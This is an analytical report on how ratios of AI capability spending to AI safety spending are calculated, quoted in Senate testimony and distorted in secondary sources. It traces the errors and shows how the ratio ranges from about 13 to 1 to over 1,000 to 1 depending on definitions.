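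Canada's November 2025 budget provided C$925.6 million over five years for public AI infrastructure, but the government had already set aside C$800 million of that. Adding the full amount to the 2024 package would raise the ratio to about 66 to 1, but may count the C$800 million twice. If the C$800 million came from the 2024 package and the safety institute's funding is unchanged, adding only the new C$125.6 million gives a ratio of about 50 to 1 going into 2026.

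Britain spends a larger share on safety. Its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, has put its funding at £66 million a year. In June 2025 the government set aside £2 billion for its national AI plan over the coming years. If it spreads the money evenly over four years, that is £500 million a year. The capability-to-safety ratio is then 6.6 to 1 if the institute's money comes out of the £2 billion, or 7.6 to 1 if it is on top of it.

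The British figures are less stable than this narrow range implies. In April 2023, the government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute, shortly after promising £900 million for computing, mostly for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Those figures would make the ratio 9 to 1. A new government shelved the £800 million supercomputer in August 2024, then revived it the following June with up to £750 million, so the ratio fell and rose again without any change in safety spending. The government also changed what it counted as safety work. In February 2025, it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

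In May 2024, a group of US senators led by Chuck Schumer called for at least $32 billion a year in non-defence federal spending on AI, as Lazzaro (2024) reported in *Senate AI group punts on regulation*. The money was for research, infrastructure and many other programmes, including the government's existing plans for chip-making. Lazzaro gives no amount for safety, so the article doesn't provide matching figures for a capability-to-safety ratio.

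Dividing $32 billion by the National Science Foundation's $10 million a year for AI safety research gives a ratio of 3,200 to 1. Congress also allowed up to $10 million for a federal AI safety institute that year, and including it lowers the ratio to 1,600 to 1. The famous figure of 2,000 to 1 falls between these ratios, but neither means much. Both compare actual safety funding with a recommended $32 billion, and a Congress that adopted the recommendation might well have raised safety funding too. In June 2025 the institute dropped "safety" from its name and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which makes it harder to say how much of any later budget counts as safety spending.

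Dividing a government's safety budget by private investment creates a different mismatch. The table does this for Canada and Britain, using the $410 billion of capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in 2025. It spreads Canada's C$50 million over the five years for which the government promised it. The exchange rates are about 72 American cents to the Canadian dollar and $1.30 to the pound.

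| Country | Public safety money a year | Against the government's own AI money | Against four companies' capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$10 million | About 50 to 1 | About 57,000 to 1 |
| Britain | £66 million | About 7 to 1 | About 4,800 to 1 |

The middle ratio describes how a government divides its own budget. Ministers control both figures, and they could improve the ratio by cancelling a supercomputer, without making anyone safer. The last ratio compares a public safety body's budget with spending by the industry it is supposed to understand. The gap is a reasonable concern, because an institute with £66 million has to test models from companies that spend that much on data centres roughly every two hours. But the ratio doesn't measure the share of spending that goes to safety, because it leaves out whatever the companies themselves spend on it. A government can also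 do little to improve the ratio when industry spending grows by hundreds of billions of dollars in a year.

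## How did the figures reach testimony and the press?

Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton testified to American or Canadian senators between July 2023 and February 2026, but none of them said that capability spending exceeds safety spending by "a thousand to one", "two thousand to one" or "ten thousand to one". Russell compared AI investment with a science budget, Bengio named a ratio he wanted to see, and Hinton guessed at a share of researchers. A machine-written wiki attributes "ten thousand to one" to Russell, but its own figures give 250 to 400 to 1.

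### Ten billion dollars a month

On 25 July 2023, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard testimony on how to regulate AI from Russell, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Bengio, a University of Montreal professor and a pioneer of the neural networks behind current systems. The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, asked whether people could still develop countermeasures against an AI system that was out of control. Russell answered that no government agency could match the resources going into building such systems. According to the printed record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he put those resources at "roughly $10 billion a month going into AGI startups", which he said was about ten times the budget of the entire National Science Foundation.

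That is a ratio of 10 to 1, but neither figure measures safety spending. The foundation also pays for physics, chemistry and biology, as Russell pointed out.

Russell gave the same subcommittee a more careful version in his *Written Testimony*. He quoted an April 2023 *Financial Times* article by the investor Ian Hogarth, which reported that eight organisations had raised $20 billion to develop artificial general intelligence. Russell added in square brackets that the money was raised in the first three months of the year, and compared it with the National Science Foundation's budget "for the same period".

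Raising $20 billion in three months works out to about $6.7 billion a month, so the spoken figure of $10 billion a month was about 50% higher. The two versions also imply different annual budgets for the foundation, $8 billion if $20 billion is ten times its quarterly budget and $12 billion if $10 billion is ten times its monthly budget. Russell may have seen newer investment figures by July, since he credited the spoken one only to "the numbers I've seen", or he may have been rounding.

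When he spoke, Russell left out Hogarth, the eight organisations, the date and the words "for the same period". The last omission could mislead listeners most, because someone who heard that $10 billion a month was ten times the foundation's budget could easily conclude that the foundation gets $1 billion a year.

Even the written version refers to money raised, and a company may take several years to spend what it raises in one quarter. Elsewhere in the testimony, Russell wrote more loosely that investors were putting "billions of dollars" a month into such projects, which is true on either figure.

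Blumenthal returned to the subject later in the hearing but didn't repeat the number. He told Russell that the point about "the tremendous amount of money" was very important, that the funding was all or mostly private, and that the government had an obligation to invest in safety. "Private" is ambiguous. Russell had been talking about investors' money for building AI, but he wrote in his testimony that most safety research is also privately funded, by foundations and individuals. A senator who wants public money to balance private money needs to specify which kind he means.

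The $20 billion came up again that December, when the Senate held a forum on the worst risks from AI. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement*, repeated the comparison with the National Science Foundation and correctly dated the figure to the first three months of the year. But he now described Hogarth as chair of the British government's taskforce on advanced AI, whereas in July he had called him an experienced venture capitalist. Hogarth had written the article as an investor, and a senator who read only the December statement might have taken the $20 billion for an official British estimate.

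Anyone calculating a capability-to-safety ratio from this testimony would have needed a safety figure from elsewhere, and the result would have depended mostly on which one they chose. Investment would be $80 billion a year at $20 billion a quarter, or $120 billion a year at $10 billion a month.

| Safety figure for 2023 | Against $80 billion | Against $120 billion |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's wider total, about $125 million | 640 to 1 | 960 to 1 |
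| Grants from three large funds, about $80 million | 1,000 to 1 | 1,500 to 1 |
| The National Science Foundation's safety programme, about $10 million | 8,000 to 1 | 12,000 to 1 |

Russell did none of these divisions, and multiplying one quarter's fundraising by four is a poor way to estimate a year's capability spending. But his figures and McAleese's give exactly "a thousand to one", and counting only the federal programme as safety spending gives a ratio close to "ten thousand to one".

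### Witnesses who asked for money without a ratio

Russell's main proposal at the hearing was regulation, not public money to match private investment. He wanted regulators to take an AI system off the market if it broke certain rules, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers. The company could not resell it until it had shown that this would never happen again. Since that could put a company out of business, Russell expected companies to spend much more of their own money on understanding their systems. In writing, he did ask for more public research funding. He called the National Science Foundation's safety programme small, said "far more is needed", and suggested an international research body comparable to CERN, the particle physics laboratory, but gave no amount for either.

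Bengio came closest to giving a capability-to-safety ratio, but his was a target for spending. In his opening statement, he said that the world should spend at least as much on safeguarding its future as on increasing AI's capabilities, which implies a ratio of at most 1 to 1 and a safety share of at least 50%. He repeated this at the end, when Senator Josh Hawley asked each witness for one or two recommendations. That time he included work on hardware, cybersecurity and national security, which is a much broader category than donors use when they count safety grants.

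By Russell's written figure, matching capability spending would have required about $80 billion a year for safety, a thousand times what the three large funds gave. A paper by Bengio, Hinton and others later that year called for less than parity, with at least a third of AI research budgets going to safety, a capability-to-safety ratio of at most 2 to 1.

Of the three witnesses, Amodei had the best access to spending figures, because he ran a company that did both capability and safety work. He asked Congress to fund better ways of testing AI systems, saying that any testing requirement would otherwise be "a rubber stamp". He suggested funding the federal standards agency, NIST, and a national computing resource for researchers, but gave no amounts. Senator Hawley questioned him closely about money, including the size of Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press had put at $300 million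 for at least 10% of the company. Hawley also described OpenAI's low-paid contractors in Kenya and asked how widespread such practices were in the AI industry, but he didn't ask what Anthropic spent on safety.

In his *Written Statement* for the December forum, Bengio (2023) called alignment research urgent and proposed several government-funded non-profit labs in different democracies, but he named no budget for them. Like Russell, he expected regulation to bring in company money, because a developer that had to prove its system safe would have a strong reason to invest in safety research. The people he thanked for comments included Ashwin Acharya, who had co-written the 2022 brief on safety's share of AI papers, but the statement doesn't quote that share.

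In *Written statement* (2023), Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked for more research on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and for a larger budget to enforce controls on chip exports. He gave no amounts or ratio. His institute was one of the two organisations that accounted for almost all AI safety spending in Farquhar's figures for 2014.

A spending ratio wouldn't have helped Bourgon's argument much. He wrote that solving alignment could plausibly take several generations, and he wanted governments to prevent smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe to build. Someone with that view could welcome a bigger safety budget and still oppose building such AI before then.

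### Hinton's one percent

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work that led to modern AI, testified before the Canadian Senate's social affairs committee on 26 February 2026. One senator asked what guardrails the government could put in place if AI needed something like a maternal instinct to keep people safe. Hinton replied that nobody yet knew how to deal with the existential threat and that hardly anyone was trying to find out: "Maybe 1% of AI researchers are working on it, maybe less" (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026).

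That matches Hinton's 99-to-1 figure of speech from 2023, but this time it was an estimate. He gave no source. The estimate counts people, not money, and is narrower than most counts of "safety", because Hinton's "it" referred to the problem of how to live with things more intelligent than ourselves. His 1% would not include researchers who study bias or test chatbots.

Headcounts are roughly consistent with his claim. McAleese's figure of 1,100 safety staff is 1.1% of Aschenbrenner's guess of 100,000 people working on machine learning. But the 1,100 include policy and advocacy staff, and many of the rest work on less direct problems, so "maybe less" is probably right.

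Hinton told the senators that Canada should fund "a lot more research" on the problem. He did not say how much, and did not repeat his 2025 call for companies to devote about a third of their computing to safety.

His evidence includes other numbers that a hurried reader could turn into a spending ratio. He said that big technology companies were investing a combined total of about a trillion dollars in data centres, and later that Britain had used about £100 million to set up a very good safety research group. At $1.30 to the pound, the ratio is about 7,700 to 1. But it compares several companies' investment over an unstated number of years with what one government spent to start one institute.

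The transcript also contains a "thousand to one" ratio, which compares an academic institute's computing with a company's. Explaining why Canada can't compete at building the most advanced AI, Hinton mentioned a former student who could have had 100 specialised AI chips at the Vector Institute, a research centre in Toronto, but left for a job with Elon Musk, where 100,000 were available. The committee's chair had just asked about safety research, so someone who skimmed the exchange could mistake the ratio for a comparison of safety with capabilities.

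The table lists the comparisons that could pass for spending ratios.

| Speaker and date | Comparison | Source the speaker gave | What it counts | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, in writing, 25 July 2023 | $20 billion in three months, ten times a science agency's budget | Hogarth's newspaper article | Private investment against public research money | Yes for the $20 billion, as Russell quotes it |
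| Russell, speaking, 25 July 2023 | $10 billion a month, ten times the same budget | "The numbers I've seen" | Private investment against public research money | Hogarth's figure gives only $6.7 billion |
| Bengio, speaking, 25 July 2023 | At least as much for safety as for capabilities | None | All money, worldwide | It is a target, so it needs no source |
| Russell, in writing, 6 December 2023 | $20 billion in three months, ten times the same budget | Hogarth's newspaper article | Private investment against public research money | Yes for the $20 billion, as Russell quotes it |
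| Hinton, speaking, 26 February 2026 | "Maybe 1%" of AI researchers | None | People | There is no source to check |

### How a wiki got to ten thousand

The EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, part of a machine-written wiki, gives the figure of 10,000 to 1 three times, in slightly different forms, in a version dated 24 December 2025. A list of spending comparisons attributes it to Stuart Russell, without saying when or where he said it. The overview leaves out Russell and puts the ratio at "1:10,000 or worse". A table of risks lists a "1:10,000 spending ratio" and describes the trend as a "stable disparity", but the page gives no earlier measurement to show that the ratio is stable.

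The ratio also contradicts the page's own totals. These put AI capabilities investment at over $100 billion a year and worldwide safety funding at $250 million to $400 million. Taking the investment as $100 billion, the ratio is

$100 billion / $400 million = 250 to 1

at the low end and

$100 billion / $250 million = 400 to 1

at the high end. So 10,000 is between 25 and 40 times too high. For it to be right with this much safety funding, capability spending would have to be between $2.5 trillion and $4 trillion a year. The page does warn readers to treat its numbers as order-of-magnitude indicators, but an error of 25 to 40 times is more than one order of magnitude.

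The ratio of 10,000 to 1 probably comes from the next item in the list, which compares the $100 billion that companies spend on building general AI with about $10 million of "public sector safety research". The arithmetic is correct, but it compares company money for capabilities with government money for safety. The overview presents the result as the ratio for the whole field.

The $10 million doesn't even match the page's figure for government money, which is about $160 million.

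| Safety figure on the page | Amount | Ratio with $100 billion for capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| "Public sector safety research" | $10 million | 10,000 to 1 |
| Government programmes | $160 million | 625 to 1 |
| All safety funding, low estimate | $250 million | 400 to 1 |
| All safety funding, high estimate | $400 million | 250 to 1 |

The $160 million is the sum of the page's entries for three safety institutes: $10 million for the American, $100 million for the British and $50 million for the Canadian. The last two look like the £100 million that Britain announced in 2023 and the C$50 million that Canada promised over five years. If so, the page lists pounds and Canadian dollars as American dollars without converting them, and counts five years of Canadian funding as one year's.

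A few lines below the 10,000 figure, the page puts climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion a year, or "20-40x larger" than AI safety funding. That ratio is about right if safety funding is $400 million, but if it is $10 million, climate philanthropy is 900 to 1,500 times larger. The page therefore uses a safety figure forty times as large for the climate comparison as for the comparison with AI investment.

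Other pages of the wiki give ratios of 100 to 1 and between 100 and 150 to 1, so someone looking for a number to quote could find one a hundred times as large as another on the same site. A later version of the page also labels the $10 million differently, so two people who cite the page could disagree about whose money it was.

The page's comparison of growth rates has a similar flaw. It says safety is falling behind because the safety field grows by about 25% a year and capabilities research by 30–40%. But its own safety headcounts rise from about 400 people in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, an average of 40% a year. On those figures, safety staff grew at least as fast as capability staff, although growth slowed to 22% in the final year.

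Russell's Senate testimony doesn't contain "ten thousand to one" as a spending ratio. He mentioned 10,000 at the July hearing, but as the number of years that an early safety standard for nuclear reactors allowed between major accidents. He might have reached the ratio by comparing two kinds of spending he mentioned in the testimony. His spoken figure of $10 billion a month is $120 billion a year, and the federal safety programme he called small was worth about $10 million a year. He could have compared the two in a talk or an interview, and the wiki could have split that remark into two list items. This is a guess, but it would explain why the $10 million is public money.

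It would also help explain why Harris credits Russell with 2,000 to 1 and the wiki with 10,000 to 1. Russell could have counted all safety money on one occasion and only public money on another. Neither remark has been found so far, so attributing the numbers to him doesn't make either more reliable.

### From papers to spending

The wiki's list of spending comparisons, headed "Capabilities vs Safety Spending", also includes the claim that "Only 1-3% of AI publications concern safety issues". The range probably comes from the *Science* paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, though the wiki omits the paper's word "estimated". The wiki still calls the figure a share of publications, but readers looking for spending figures will probably mistake it for one because of the heading.

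DailyAI made a milder mistake when its summary changed the estimate of two percent of papers to "less than 2%". That makes the figure an upper limit, so the claim is false if the true share is 2.1%.

### Recurring kinds of error

Some of these mistakes change a ratio far more than others.

- Dividing one owner's money by another's did the most damage. The wiki set company spending against public safety research and presented the result as the ratio for all safety funding, which made it 25 to 40 times too high by its own totals.
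- Leaving out the period can be nearly as bad. Russell dropped "for the same period" when he spoke, and a listener who compared a month of AI investment with a year of science funding would be wrong by a factor of twelve. The wiki's apparent treatment of Canada's five-year promise as one year's money is a fivefold error.
- A count of papers or people can pass for money without anyone stating it wrongly. The wiki did this by putting the 1–3% in a list about spending. Hinton's 1% of researchers would be just as easy to misuse, and nobody can say how large the error would be without knowing what each researcher costs.
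- Speakers move the boundary of "safety" without announcing it. Bengio asked for parity twice in one afternoon, and the second time he included cybersecurity and national security. Hinton's 1% covers a single problem.
- People drop hedges and sometimes add emphasis. "Estimated" disappeared between the *Science* paper and the wiki, which also added "or worse" to a ratio that was already far too high.
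- Rounding in speech usually matters least. Russell's $10 billion a month was 50% above the figure in his written testimony, which would turn 1,000 to 1 into 1,500 to 1.
- A respected name can make a number look better supported than it is. Hogarth's $20 billion looked more official once Russell introduced him by his government post, and Russell himself now gets the credit for two ratios that differ fivefold.

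## How far does the ratio move when the definitions change?

Four reasonable definitions of safety spending and four of capability spending give sixteen possible ratios for 2025. They range from 13 to 1 up to 1,240 to 1, and none reaches 2,000 to 1. The choice of definitions alone can therefore change the ratio almost a hundredfold. Most of the spread comes from how capability spending is defined, mainly from whether it includes data centres.

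### Four safety figures

Philanthropic money is the easiest part to count. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people looking for grants, lists 11 funders that together gave about $550 million for AI safety in 2025. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $400 million of that. Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises large donors, was second with $60 million.

The $400 million is the bulletin's own sum of public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports a lower figure of $351 million committed in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, up from $168 million in 2024. The bulletin's sum may be higher because the two funds also pay for policy work or for projects on other catastrophic risks. Using the funder's figure lowers the total to about $505 million.

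A commitment isn't the same as a year's spending. In 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Suppose that every grant lasts two years and the recipient spends half in each. Spending from Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025 would then be half of that year's commitments plus half of the previous year's:

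($168 million + $351 million) / 2 = about $260 million.

Adding the other funders' $154 million brings the total to a little over $400 million. A fair range for philanthropic money in 2025 is therefore $400 million to $550 million, with $500 million as a reasonable middle value. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) gives an estimate on the same scale, that between 30 and 60 people directed "hundreds of millions of dollars" in AI safety grants that year. Hazell had just left Coefficient Giving, so this isn't a fully independent check.

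Even in this figure, the line between safety and other spending is not always clear. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit that gave $30 million, also funds work on the welfare of AI systems, which is not safety in the sense used here. Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million for safety research, but its wider AI programme puts more emphasis on speeding up capabilities, so the foundation belongs on both sides of the ratio.

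The $500 million is nearly four times the $133 million that Tristan Harris recalled in late 2025 for safety research organisations. He may have been thinking of an earlier year or a narrower group of organisations.

The British, Canadian and American government safety institutes add about $103 million. Britain's reports funding of £66 million a year (about $86 million), Canada's was promised an average of C$10 million a year (about $7 million), and Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American one in 2024. None of these is an audited figure for 2025. Institutes in other countries might bring the total to $150 million.

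Company safety teams are much harder to estimate. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* put the full cost of a safety researcher at $400,000 a year at DeepMind and $600,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. Applying those costs to Stephen McAleese's 2025 headcount gives

30 × $0.4 million + 15 × $0.6 million + 40 × $0.6 million = $45 million.

This is probably too low. Salaries have risen, the headcount misses part-time safety work, and those costs don't leave much for computing.

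Anthropic's computing costs lead to a much higher number. The company spent $4.381 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. EconoTimes puts the first half at $2.334 billion, so the third quarter alone cost about $2 billion. If spending kept growing, the full year came to around $7 billion. Suppose that half of this went to research, and that safety took 6% of the research half, as Anthropic estimated for one week in July 2026. Safety computing would then be

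0.06 × 0.5 × $7 billion = $210 million.

If OpenAI and Google DeepMind each spent as much, the three companies' total would be $630 million. That is generous to OpenAI, whose best-known safety team reportedly got only 1% to 2% of the company's computing before the team closed. A guess of $200 million is near the middle of the range from $45 million to $630 million on a logarithmic scale.

The broad count adds research on robustness, explainability and fairness, most of it at universities. Nobody seems to have measured what this research costs. Data from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory imply about 56,000 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, or just over 9,000 a year, and the number was rising. Ten thousand articles at an assumed $100,000 each would cost $1 billion. Halving or doubling the assumed cost gives $500 million or $2 billion. Some of the articles come from groups already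 included in the narrower counts.

### Four capability figures

No leading company publishes its AI research spending separately, so the two research figures start from total costs. OpenAI's total costs were $34 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts relayed by capefearadvisors. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. Adding that loss to Anthropic's revenue, which was $1.163 billion in the first half of 2025 and almost certainly higher in the second, gives operating costs above $10 billion for the year. Together the two companies spent about $45 billion, including sales and answering customers' queries.

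If half of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined $45 billion in costs went to research, and Google DeepMind, Meta and the other leading developers together spent as much on research as these two, the industry's research spending was also about $45 billion. Counting only OpenAI and Anthropic halves the estimate to about $22 billion. Counting all their costs as research, and doubling the total to include the other developers, raises it to $90 billion.

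The same assumptions work for computing. OpenAI paid close to half of its $34 billion to Microsoft, presumably mostly for computing. Adding roughly $16 billion of that to Anthropic's $7 billion gives $23 billion. If half of that total went to research, doubling that half to include the other companies gives $23 billion again, with a range of $12 billion to $46 billion.

Capital spending is much better documented. Tom's Hardware put the 2025 total for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at about $410 billion. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, which adds up the cash payments in the companies' filings, gives $376.1 billion. The larger figure probably includes leased equipment. According to the site, filings don't separate AI from other data centres, and Amazon's capital spending also covers warehouses. The total is therefore less uncertain than the share of it related to AI.

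AIAIAI.FYI calculates worldwide AI investment by adding the four companies' capital spending to the private money that AI companies raised, which was $211 billion in 2025 according to the data firm Crunchbase. Using the $410 billion figure for capital spending gives a total of about $620 billion. This total leaves out government programmes, but it also counts some money twice, since a start-up can raise a billion dollars and pay it to a cloud company, which then spends it on a data centre. Counting only the private funding would give $211 billion.

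The number at the top of that site is far larger, about $1.78 trillion, because it is a running total that began on 1 January 2025. Dividing it by one year of philanthropic grants would give about 3,600 to 1.

| Input for 2025 | Low | Middle | High | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic grants | $400 million | $500 million | $550 million | Commitments, some of them for later years |
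| Government safety institutes | $85 million | $100 million | $150 million | Announced budgets, not all for 2025 |
| Company safety teams | $45 million | $200 million | $630 million | Guesswork about staff and computing |
| Other robustness and fairness research | $500 million | $1 billion | $2 billion | Assumed cost per article |
| Research and training computing | $12 billion | $23 billion | $46 billion | Assumed research share |
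| Research at leading AI companies | $22 billion | $45 billion | $90 billion | Assumed research share |
| Capital spending by four companies | $376 billion | $410 billion | $410 billion | Not all of it is for AI |
| Worldwide AI investment | $211 billion | $620 billion | $620 billion | Some money counts twice |

### The sixteen ratios

All amounts in the grid are in billions of dollars. Each safety figure includes the ones above it, so the four totals are 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.8.

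| Safety spending | Research computing | Company research | Capital spending | Worldwide investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic | 23 ÷ 0.5 = 46* | 45 ÷ 0.5 = 90† | 410 ÷ 0.5 = 820* | 620 ÷ 0.5 = 1,240* |
| Plus governments | 23 ÷ 0.6 = 38* | 45 ÷ 0.6 = 75† | 410 ÷ 0.6 = 683* | 620 ÷ 0.6 = 1,033* |
| Plus company teams | 23 ÷ 0.8 = 29* | 45 ÷ 0.8 = 56 | 410 ÷ 0.8 = 513* | 620 ÷ 0.8 = 775* |
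| Broad count | 23 ÷ 1.8 = 13* | 45 ÷ 1.8 = 25† | 410 ÷ 1.8 = 228* | 620 ÷ 1.8 = 344* |

\* Different kinds of expense: mostly salaries and grants on the safety side, chips, buildings or investors' money on the other.

† Similar kinds of expense, but the two sides cover different institutions.

The only cell without a mark compares research at the leading companies with safety work by donors, governments and those same companies, and its ratio is 56 to 1. The match is still imperfect, because the safety side includes policy work and training programmes, and nobody has added up the equivalent for capabilities. Strictly, the companies' $0.2 billion of safety work should also be subtracted from the $45 billion, but that changes the ratio by less than half a percent.

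The two cells marked with a dagger leave out the companies' own safety work. The broad count has the opposite problem because it includes fairness research at universities worldwide, while the $45 billion capability figure leaves out what those universities spend on making AI more capable.

The ratio of 56 is less exact than it looks. With the lowest capability figure and the highest safety figures, the ratio is $22 billion / $1.33 billion, or about 17 to 1. With the highest capability figure and the lowest safety figures, it is $90 billion / $0.53 billion, or about 170 to 1. The errors are unlikely to all push the ratio in the same direction, so the true ratio is probably well inside that range.

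Someone who wants to know how the companies divide their own money should leave out donors and governments altogether. On the middle values that is

$45 billion / $0.2 billion = 225 to 1.

This ratio is four times as high as the one in the unmarked cell and much less certain, because the estimate for company safety teams has a fourteenfold range. The ratio would be about 71 to 1 if safety spending were $630 million, and 1,000 to 1 if it were $45 million.

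### Which choice matters most

The ratio is a division, so it is hard to see from the grid how much each choice contributes. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

log R = log D − log N

In base 10, an increase of 1 in log R means the ratio is ten times as large, and an increase of 0.3 means it has roughly doubled. The effects of successive choices on log R add up.

| Change of definition | Effect on the ratio | Change in log R |
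|---|---|---|
| From research computing to all company research | 2.0 times higher | +0.29 |
| From company research to capital spending | 9.1 times higher | +0.96 |
| From capital spending to worldwide investment | 1.5 times higher | +0.18 |
| Adding governments to philanthropy | 1.2 times lower | −0.08 |
| Adding company safety teams | 1.3 times lower | −0.12 |
| Adding robustness and fairness research | 2.25 times lower | −0.35 |

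Moving all the way across the grid changes the definition of capability spending and adds 1.43 to log R. Moving all the way down changes the definition of safety spending and subtracts just over 0.55. The capability definition therefore shifts log R about two and a half times as much as the safety definition. The single step from research budgets to data centres shifts it more than all three changes to the safety definition combined.

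That ranking holds only under fairly ordinary definitions of safety. If someone adds the $5 billion that Meta says it spent on safety and security in 2023, most of which has nothing to do with advanced AI, the broad count rises to $6.8 billion and the distance from the top of the grid to the bottom doubles to 1.13. If someone else counts only a tenth of the philanthropic money, because they think the rest doesn't go to the core problem of controlling superintelligent AI, the distance between the two safety figures grows to 2.13, compared with 1.43 for the denominator. People who disagree that strongly about what safety means will get very different ratios however they count data centres.

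Counting 1% of the four companies' capital spending as safety spending would cut the ratio from 820:1 to 88:1. That is a change of 0.97 in log R, slightly more than the step from research budgets to data centres. Safety researchers use the data centres, but nobody outside the companies knows whether their share is 1% or 0.05%.

Data on company research spending is missing, and the range used here runs from $22 billion to $90 billion. That changes the ratio by a factor of about four (0.61 in log R), slightly more than the difference between counting only philanthropic grants as safety spending and using the broad count. Knowing what the leading companies spend on research would therefore narrow the range of ratios more than settling whether fairness research counts as safety.

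### Which cells match the famous figures

Comparing company research with philanthropic grants gives the ratio closest to 100 to 1, at 90 to 1, or a safety share of 1.1%. The share is below 1% in all eight cells that use capital spending or worldwide investment and above 1% in the other eight. So on the middle values, "less than one percent" is true of 2025 only if data centres are counted. The high estimate for company research would bring some of the research cells below 1% as well.

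"A thousand to one" matches the ratio of worldwide investment to philanthropic and government money, which is 1,033 to 1. The ratios in the cells on either side, 820 and 1,240, could also be loosely called a thousand to one. All three compare grants and public budgets with spending that goes largely into buildings and chips.

No cell is close to 2,000 to 1. The highest ratio would be 1,550 to 1 ($620 billion / $0.4 billion), using the bottom of the range for philanthropic money. Counting Coefficient Giving's $351 million as all safety spending gives 1,770 to 1, but that ignores every other donor.

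The new grant figures also weaken the most plausible reconstruction of Harris's 2,000-to-1 ratio for 2024, which divided about $200 billion of capital spending by about $100 million of safety spending. Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million that year, which would lower the ratio to about 1,190 to 1. Harris's ratio could still have been right for 2024 under a narrower definition of safety spending, since Coefficient Giving's total includes security and field-building, or if only money spent, not money committed, was counted. For 2025, the ratio would be right only if safety spending were much lower than donors' own records indicate.

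### What happens if the year changes

Philanthropic funding is growing so fast that a ratio can be badly out of date within months. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. It expects its 2026 total to pass $1 billion. One grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is almost as large as its 2024 total.

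The other funders' expected giving brings the *AI safety funder bulletin* total for 2026 to about $1.8 billion. Capital spending is also growing, but more slowly. AIAIAI.FYI counts $496.7 billion in the first three quarters and assumes another $201.9 billion in the fourth, for a total of about $699 billion. For a fair comparison, the 2025 calculation has to use the same kind of cash figures from company filings.

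| Capital spending | Philanthropic money | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $376 billion (2025) | $0.5 billion (2025) | About 750 to 1 |
| $699 billion (2026) | $1.8 billion (2026, expected) | About 390 to 1 |
| $699 billion (2026) | $0.5 billion (2025) | About 1,400 to 1 |

If the forecasts hold, the ratio will have roughly halved in a year when capital spending nearly doubled. But someone who divides the latest capital spending by last year's grants, often the newest complete data, will conclude that the ratio almost doubled.

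The $1.8 billion total is uncertain. It includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The bulletin assumes that a quarter of the $1 billion the foundation plans to give away goes to AI safety, but the foundation's programme in this area also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. The $350 million expected from Longview is double its figure for the first half of the year. Leaving out the OpenAI Foundation raises the 2026 ratio to about 450 to 1, still far below 750 to 1.

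The foundation's money also makes "philanthropic" a less useful label, because its wealth comes from the value of an AI company. Anthropic is another case, since Sacra reports that it recorded about $2 billion of charges for matching donations in the third quarter of 2026. If some of that money reaches safety groups, it could be counted as a company cost on one side of a ratio and as philanthropy on the other.

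### How the safety side gets too big

Most of the distortions described so far make safety spending look too small, but totals that add up many years of giving make it look too large.

In October 2026, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and its culture, published a map of nearly $3 billion in funding for the AI existential-risk field. Dividing the four companies' $410 billion by $3 billion gives about 137 to 1, a sixth of the ratio calculated from one year of philanthropic grants. But her total mixes past grants, transfers between organisations and projected commitments, so it cannot be used as the safety spending for any single year.

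Transfers between funders inflate the total because the same dollar is counted more than once. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund is one of the first backers of Lightcone Commons, a fund that started in 2026. If a dollar goes from Coefficient Giving through both funds to a researcher, adding up every grant counts it three times.

This is a problem for anyone who borrows the $3 billion figure, but it doesn't make Weiss-Blatt wrong to compile it. She is asking who pays for the movement and how much influence those funders have. According to Fortune (2025), she had spent years mapping think tanks and non-profits, including hundreds of groups that want strict AI regulation or a halt to advanced systems. She argued that much of their money came from a small circle of donors connected to effective altruism, including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. Pledges are relevant to her question because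 an organisation that expects money next year can hire people and make plans now. The 2025 grants also support her point about concentration, since Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70% of the total.

Others have drawn stronger conclusions from her research than a funding total can support. According to Fortune, the investor David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her research in November 2025 to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. But you can't tell from who funds a campaign how many people would have distrusted AI without it.

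The Bull Moose Project, an American advocacy group, gives a much larger total. The *New York Post* reported its claim that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had "already spent $5.9 billion" and publicly pledged $37.8 billion more. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post that quotes the story, called it deceptive. The *Post* story also put donations to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations at $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. Much of the rest probably went to other causes, since Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare.

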